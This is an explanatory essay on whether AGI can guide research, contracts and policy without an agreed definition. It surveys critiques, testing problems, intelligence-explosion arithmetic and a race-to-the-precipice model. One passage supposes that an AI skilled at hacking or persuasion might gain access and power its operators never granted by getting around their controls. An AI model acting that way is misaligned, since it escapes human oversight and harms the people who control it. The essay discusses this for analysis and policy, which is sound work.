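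Microsoft and OpenAI could have written a clause that a panel could apply. They might have asked an arbitration body to keep a sealed set of tasks from paid work, weighted by the number of people who do each kind, and to hire skilled workers for comparison. Either company could have requested a test once a year. A system would have passed if it beat the median worker on at least 80% of a random sample of tasks, at no more than the worker's cost. An inconclusive result would have counted as a failure. The companies would have known when the payments stopped, even if they still disagreed about whether the system was generally intelligent.

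## Can a goal without an agreed definition still direct research and policy?

Microsoft and OpenAI could replace AGI with dates and a sum of money because their contract only had to settle what each company owed the other. A research field can't replace its goal as easily, but it may need less precision than a contract does. Medical researchers, for example, work towards better health without agreeing exactly what health is. Some critics think AGI can't guide research or policy in this way and want people to stop using it as a goal, but others think a vague goal can still give clear direction.

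### The case for dropping AGI as the main goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six problems that they say talk of AGI makes worse:

1. **Illusion of consensus:** people use the same term and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
2. **Bad science:** vague concepts lead to badly designed experiments and claims that nobody can refute.
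3. **Presumed neutrality:** researchers present choices about values as purely technical.
4. **Goal lottery:** luck or money, rather than merit, determines which goals people adopt.
5. **Generality debt:** developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
6. **Exclusion:** other disciplines, and the people AI affects, have little say in its goals.

The second problem is that exploratory research, which looks for something interesting, can be presented as confirmatory research, which tests a prediction. Suppose a team tries a new model on 20 tasks without saying in advance which ones matter. If each task has a 5% chance of producing an impressive result by luck, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The team can then present that result as progress towards AGI. A narrower goal would make this easier to notice.

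One historical example of the goal lottery is that most of the field neglected neural networks for decades, while the AI industry invested heavily in expert systems, which follow rules written by people. This is a good argument for funding several approaches at once. It is weaker evidence against AGI as a goal, because the neglect began long before the term was common, and DeepMind, which explicitly set out to build AGI, was an early supporter of neural networks.

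Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific goals, more varied goals and approaches, and a larger role for outsiders in choosing them. For example, developers could spread computing power more evenly instead of concentrating it on AGI. They accept that a better definition might avoid some of the problems, and credit the Levels of AGI with separating several disagreements that earlier accounts mixed together. But they doubt that a better definition would be enough. Many people like AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also expect the words "general" and "intelligence" to attract hype however carefully researchers define them.

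Some critics of AGI as a research goal propose that if the field still wants one overall goal, it should be supporting and benefiting human beings. This is even vaguer than AGI, but they argue that researchers already know how to check whether a particular product meets people's needs, so the broad goal can guide the choice of narrower ones that have their own tests. A supporter of AGI could defend it in the same way. The critics' objections that general ability may be the wrong thing to want, or that the term attracts too much hype, are therefore stronger than their objection that it is vague.

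Specific goals can also mislead. A benchmark score is a very specific goal, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves criticise researchers for chasing high scores that are weak evidence of performance in real use.

### Testing a system that has no defined scope

Engineers usually test a product for a stated use. A lift has a maximum load, and a regulator approves a drug for particular illnesses at particular doses. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that nobody can test AGI for safety in this way because its uses are undefined. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their paper, reports that they conclude developers should build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

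Statistics supports part of this argument, because random sampling needs an agreed collection of tasks to draw from. No such collection exists for a system meant to handle any task, so a good result on one set of tasks doesn't guarantee good results on others.

People do use general-purpose technology safely, however. Nobody tests a computer for every possible use, but a hospital can test the software that controls a ventilator. It could likewise test a general AI model on summarising patients' notes. Unlike a program built only for that task, though, the model would have other abilities. It might help a user write malicious code, for example, so the hospital would also have to restrict what people could ask it to do.

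The argument is therefore strong against the claim that a general system is safe for every use, but weaker against using one for a tested purpose with enforced limits. A better definition of AGI wouldn't solve the problem, because people could still use a system that scored 100% in *A Definition of AGI* for things nobody had tested.

Gebru and Torres also trace the pursuit of AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, through a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism and effective altruism. This claim is about why some people want AGI, and whether it is true doesn't affect the argument about testing.

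### Who gains from the vagueness

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the vagueness of AGI helps the companies selling it, and that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". For example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has dismissed the climate costs of AI by arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change, so AGI offers the best chance. AI Now objects that people who proposed technical solutions in the past at least had to explain how those solutions would work.

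A goal that always seems close also justifies continued investment in data centres, which favours the few companies that can afford them. AI Now adds that the goal gives governments an excuse not to deal with the effects of existing AI. It also makes technologists seem like experts on everything, according to AI Now, which devalues the expertise of people such as nurses who know the work AI is supposed to change.

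Companies do have these incentives, and AI Snake Oil likewise notes that they could gain customers, staff and investment by declaring that they have built AGI. But a company can benefit from a vague claim that later turns out to be true, so the incentives justify asking for evidence but don't suggest that AGI is impossible. Vagueness can also cause problems for the companies, as OpenAI and Microsoft found when their contract depended on the term.

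AI Now cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, an American programme of the 1980s, as a warning. Fear of Japanese competition helped to justify the programme, which spent about a billion dollars and which AI Now calls a failure even on its own terms. Its specific targets, such as a military vehicle that could drive itself, made its shortcomings easier to see, though they did not make it succeed. A programme to build AGI could spend far more without anyone being able to show that it had missed its target.

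### Why AGI might not be a milestone

In their essay on AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and Narayanan argue more broadly that a declaration of AGI, under any definition, should not change what businesses or governments do. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but a definition has to describe the system itself. The effects also depend on products, training, laws and how companies reorganise their work. Nobody can therefore know when a system is released whether it will transform the economy, and people could recognise AGI only in retrospect.

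They consider it a category error to test in a laboratory whether a system meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, because outperforming people at most work depends on the world as well as on the system. For example, a medical researcher's job may include experiments on patients. Society should not let an AI system run those experiments on its own, so the system could not do the whole job, however capable it was.

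This argument works better against definitions based on actual economic effects than against definitions based on ability. Testers could assess ability by placing a system in a sample of real jobs, without waiting for the whole economy to adopt it, although some jobs, like the medical researcher's, would still be off limits.

Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. Among the examples in Dario Amodei's description of powerful AI, proving theorems is a capability, while ordering materials and directing experiments are powers that people would have to grant. Kapoor and Narayanan expect commercial incentives and regulation to keep people in control of those powers, even as capabilities grow.

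The blogger oliviahelens replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that intelligence has historically tended to bring power. Powerful people are not always the cleverest, but they can hire clever people, and AI systems could hire both people and other AI systems. The reply identifies a weakness in the distinction, since hacking and persuasion are capabilities, and a system good enough at them might gain access that nobody meant to give it. The distinction is most useful when the operator's controls are stronger than the system's ability to get around them.

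She also argues that slow adoption reveals more about institutions than about AI, and that a slow change can still be unprecedented. But she grants that Kapoor and Narayanan may be completely right about the speed of adoption, so she is not arguing that the effects will be sudden.

### Could automated AI research have sudden effects?

The best argument for sudden effects starts with the fact that AI developers can use a new model in their own research straight away, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to change how they work. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion".

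Whether this happens depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe the condition with a number, *r*. It is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort spent on it doubles. In a simple version, AI does all the research, the hardware stays the same, and software that is twice as efficient does research twice as fast. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

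2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months and *r* is 2, the next takes about 8.5 months and the one after that 6. If *r* is 0.5, they take 24 and 48 months. Progress therefore speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Kapoor and Narayanan point to obstacles that this simple version leaves out, including the cost of computing power, the need for real-world data, and researchers' tendency to follow fashionable ideas. Toner (2025) adds in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* that AI lacked research judgement. METR's estimate of how much progress at Anthropic has sped up suggests that AI already helps a great deal, but a faster rate doesn't show that each improvement will bring the next one sooner.

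Kapoor and Narayanan accept that they may be wrong about recursive self-improvement and recommend an early warning system for it. They point out that AGI could arrive long before or long after recursive self-improvement. People who expect sudden effects could agree and still consider the danger urgent. Both sides would learn more from tracking how much AI research AI systems can do than from deciding whether a model is AGI.

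### A direction seen from far away

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area as seen from Los Angeles. The direction is obvious from far away, but travellers who arrive can argue about where the area begins. Nick Bostrom similarly told TRT World that details of the terrain come into view as one approaches the surface.

A goal without an agreed definition can still direct research and policy while people who define it differently need to take the same next steps. Similarly, San Francisco and San Jose lie in almost the same direction from Los Angeles, so two people going to different cities can share a car for hours. Once they reach Palo Alto, which is between the two cities, one has to go north and the other south.

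Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in a 2026 essay that the term AGI, which she describes as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, is no longer useful. In the early 2000s, when AI could only do narrow tasks such as filtering spam, the term was a useful way to refer to something much more general. Today's best systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others, so people who hear the term may imagine quite different things. She thinks this was already a problem in 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways.

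If the comparison is right, arguments about the boundary should increase as systems improve. Toner notes that serious people claimed AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was at least a decade away. This fits the prediction, but hype could also produce more claims and arguments, so the disagreement alone doesn't show that AGI is close.

Benchmark results offer some evidence that researchers can work in a common direction without agreeing on a definition of AGI. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so researchers with different definitions could often see the same new model as progress. This agreement has limits because a model can do well on ARC-AGI-2 and badly on ARC-AGI-3.

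The comparison fails if definitions lead research in different directions from the start. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik says that mental abilities can conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but because their minds change so rapidly, they plan poorly for the long term. AI developers with a limited budget may face similar trade-offs. A team that wants a system to do most office work might train it on more examples of that work, while a team that accepts François Chollet's definition would try to make it learn from fewer examples.

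A clear direction also doesn't guarantee that research following it will reach AGI. In an early 2025 survey cited by AI Now, 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Models have improved greatly since then, and the result depends on what the respondents understood by AGI. But if the majority was right, companies could make steady progress for years and still have to switch to a different approach.

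### Steering, stopping and judging danger

How precise a goal must be depends on what people use it for. To direct research, a team needs to know which of two results is better, but it doesn't need to define when the goal has been reached. For example, a team that wants a model to work reliably for longer can compare two versions by their METR time horizons without deciding how long a horizon counts as AGI. The team still needs to specify what it wants to improve, because a version that can work for longer might be worse at learning.

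People need a precise success criterion to know when to stop. A funder who promises to pay until AGI arrives needs a threshold, a test and a judge, as does a company that plans to stop development at AGI or a government that wants to end a programme. None of them can determine that AGI has arrived from progress in the right direction alone.

Judging danger also requires thresholds, but AGI is a poor one. A system could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack even if it failed half the tasks in a general test, and people need to know about that ability before the attack. OpenAI's separate thresholds for cyber abilities suit this purpose better. Pei Wang told TRT World that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI would be "simply impossible", but regulators don't need such a regulation if they can name the abilities they are worried about.

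Toner recommends naming a specific event and explaining why it would change the world. Her examples include fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion; AI as adaptable as people, which could cause massive job losses; AI that could supply its own energy and chips and so no longer needed people; and AI that is conscious or deserves moral consideration. These are more informative than "AGI" because each comes with a reason to care about it, though not all are easy to test. An auditor could check a company's records to see whether AI had automated its research, but there is no accepted test for machine consciousness.

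A definition can also be useful for one purpose and irrelevant to another. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd discusses the standard that employers would prefer an AI to a human for almost any job, and says that current systems clearly had not met it. That standard would help someone planning for unemployment, but a biosecurity official could not wait for AI to meet it.

### A race without an agreed finish

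Officials and companies often describe AI development as a race to AGI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission did so without specifying how to tell when AGI has been reached. AI Now argues that talk of a race makes AGI seem inevitable, because it implies that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

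A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures the enmity between them. Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader then chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*

up to a maximum of 1. If it were more careful, the other team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* is 0.4, the chance falls to 50%.

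In the model, one team wins everything at a definite moment. If AGI is a matter of degree, there may be no such moment, and a small lead may be worth much less. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect adoption to take decades, think a lead of a few months matters little. In May 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones in AI models, but thought the United States had a greater advantage in cloud computing, digitisation and workforce training.

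Their conclusion depends on AI progress not accelerating itself. If *r* is above 1 and AI can do nearly all AI research, a lead of a few months could grow, and the first company to automate its research might gain a decisive advantage. The important milestone would then be automated research, which a company could reach without a system that met most definitions of AGI.

A race can also continue without a finish line. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for decades over the number and quality of their nuclear weapons, and neither could win by reaching a particular number. AI companies can likewise compete indefinitely for customers and higher benchmark scores. But competitors in such a race have no natural stopping point, and each may fear that a rival is closer to a decisive advantage than it appears.

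In the model, teams cut precautions because they believe that the winner takes everything, whether or not that is true. If one government announced that it had reached AGI, its rival could reject the definition and continue, or believe the announcement and speed up. Governments that wanted to slow down together would therefore do better to agree on a limit on computing power, which doesn't require a shared definition of AGI.
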